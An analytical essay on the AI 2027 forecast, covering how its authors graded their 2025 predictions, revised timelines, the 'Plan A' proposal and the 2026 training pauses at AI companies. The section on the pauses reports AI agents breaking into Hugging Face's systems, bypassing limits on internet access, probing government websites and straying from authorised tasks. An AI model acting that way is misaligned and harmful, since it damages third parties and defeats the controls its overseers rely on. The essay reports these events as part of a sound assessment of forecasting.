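Readers who want to know what will actually happen need another step. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2029 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If she thinks the chance of a serious slowdown is 30%, her overall forecast is

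(0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 45%.

Someone who quoted the 60% as a plain prediction would be repeating the newspapers' mistake in a new form.

The team has also published "AI 2040: Plan A", which, unlike AI 2027, recommends a course of action. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper report, says the plan would use global regulation to delay superintelligence until 2040, open data centres to outside inspection, and tax the gains from automation to pay people who lose their jobs. Anyone who wants a plan adopted has a reason to make the alternative sound close and dangerous. Keeping the forecast and the plan in separate documents helps guard against this, as does the team's habit of publishing revisions that make its forecasts less alarming.

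### Grading the first predictions

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace the scenario predicted for 2025. They estimated that progress overall had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice.

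| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The prediction for the programming test was one of the clearest misses. Scores were at 72% when AI 2027 made the prediction, and they rose about a fifth as much as it predicted.

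The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 predictions with numbers were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, or a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category first, because they think computing power is a weaker sign than AI ability of how close the important milestones are. Their reason is good, and their method also gives a figure less flattering to AI 2027.

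One result was affected by an error in the published AI 2027 graph, which was corrected in December 2025. The length of programming task that AI could complete had grown at only 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the AI 2027 model.

They then used the overall pace to revise the dates. The story's crucial year begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, reaching that point would take 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months, until the end of 2027, and that year's events would last until mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected these events between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

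In the August 2026 update, the team put the pace at roughly 70–90%. Part of the increase comes from a change in grading, which left out old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, and so dropped the programming test. That is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but readers cannot compare the two figures directly.

The August update also reports clear misses. In the scenario, China's government starts merging the country's AI research into a single national effort in mid-2026, but the team found no sign of this. The scenario also predicted much more public worry about AI than surveys showed. Its estimate that China's best models would be about six months behind was more accurate, since the gap was four months by one measure.

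AI 2027 was graded by its own authors, which usually deserves suspicion, as the very different scores for Kurzweil's predictions showed. But every prediction and result is in a public spreadsheet, so critics can grade them again. A more serious limit is that the predictions scored so far mostly test whether trends continued. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades, could accept nearly all of these results. The dispute is about what happens once AI does most of the research, and whether the resulting systems would have the goals their makers intended. A reader commenting on the grading on LessWrong pointed out that a claim that a model is safe can't be scored the way a programming test can.

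### The pauses of 2026

During 2026, AI companies began to slow some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 12 September, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for industry and governments to coordinate the speed of progress. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he agreed.

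Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

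The world has fallen behind AI 2027's schedule mainly because AI 2027 predicted some things too soon, not because people heeded it. The 65% figure for 2025 describes progress before any of these pauses, so they can't have caused that shortfall. They were also too short to explain most of the shortfall in the August update, which found progress 10–30% below the predicted pace. Two weeks is about 3% of the 16 months between publication and that update.

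The pauses could still explain a delay in 2027, but it would be hard to attribute them to the scenario. OpenAI had a strong reason to stop and check its systems after they had attacked another company, and would have had it even if nobody had written AI 2027. The scenario may have made managers quicker to see such an incident as a warning of something worse. Establishing this would require records of their discussions or testimony from people who were there. It is hardly possible to compare companies that read the forecast with companies that did not, because nearly everyone in the industry had heard of it.

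Critics who blame the scenario for the AI race have the same problem. Companies were already competing when it appeared, and revenue grew faster than predicted, which gave investors a reason to spend more regardless of the scenario's story about China.

### What 2027 can settle

The team's forecasts have moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the team's dates slightly earlier. A further update followed a report by METR in the autumn. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, which discusses that update, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, which he presents as lower than the team's own estimate. He complains that many people changed their forecasts only after METR's report,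 although the AI companies had been describing the same pace for months. If so many forecasters changed their views because of one report, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

Some sceptics have published their own forecasts. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way, and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. The attack on Hugging Face already makes the second prediction look doubtful, though "scary" is vague enough that people could dispute this.

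In November 2026, Kokotajlo debated the economist Ege Erdil (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference. If we treat Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, the arrival of such AI before 2029 would favour his forecast by 2.5 to 1 (0.5/0.2), and its absence would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1 (0.8/0.5). Neither result would show which of them is the better forecaster in general. A long pause in AI development would make the comparison unfair unless both had said beforehand whether their figures allowed for one.
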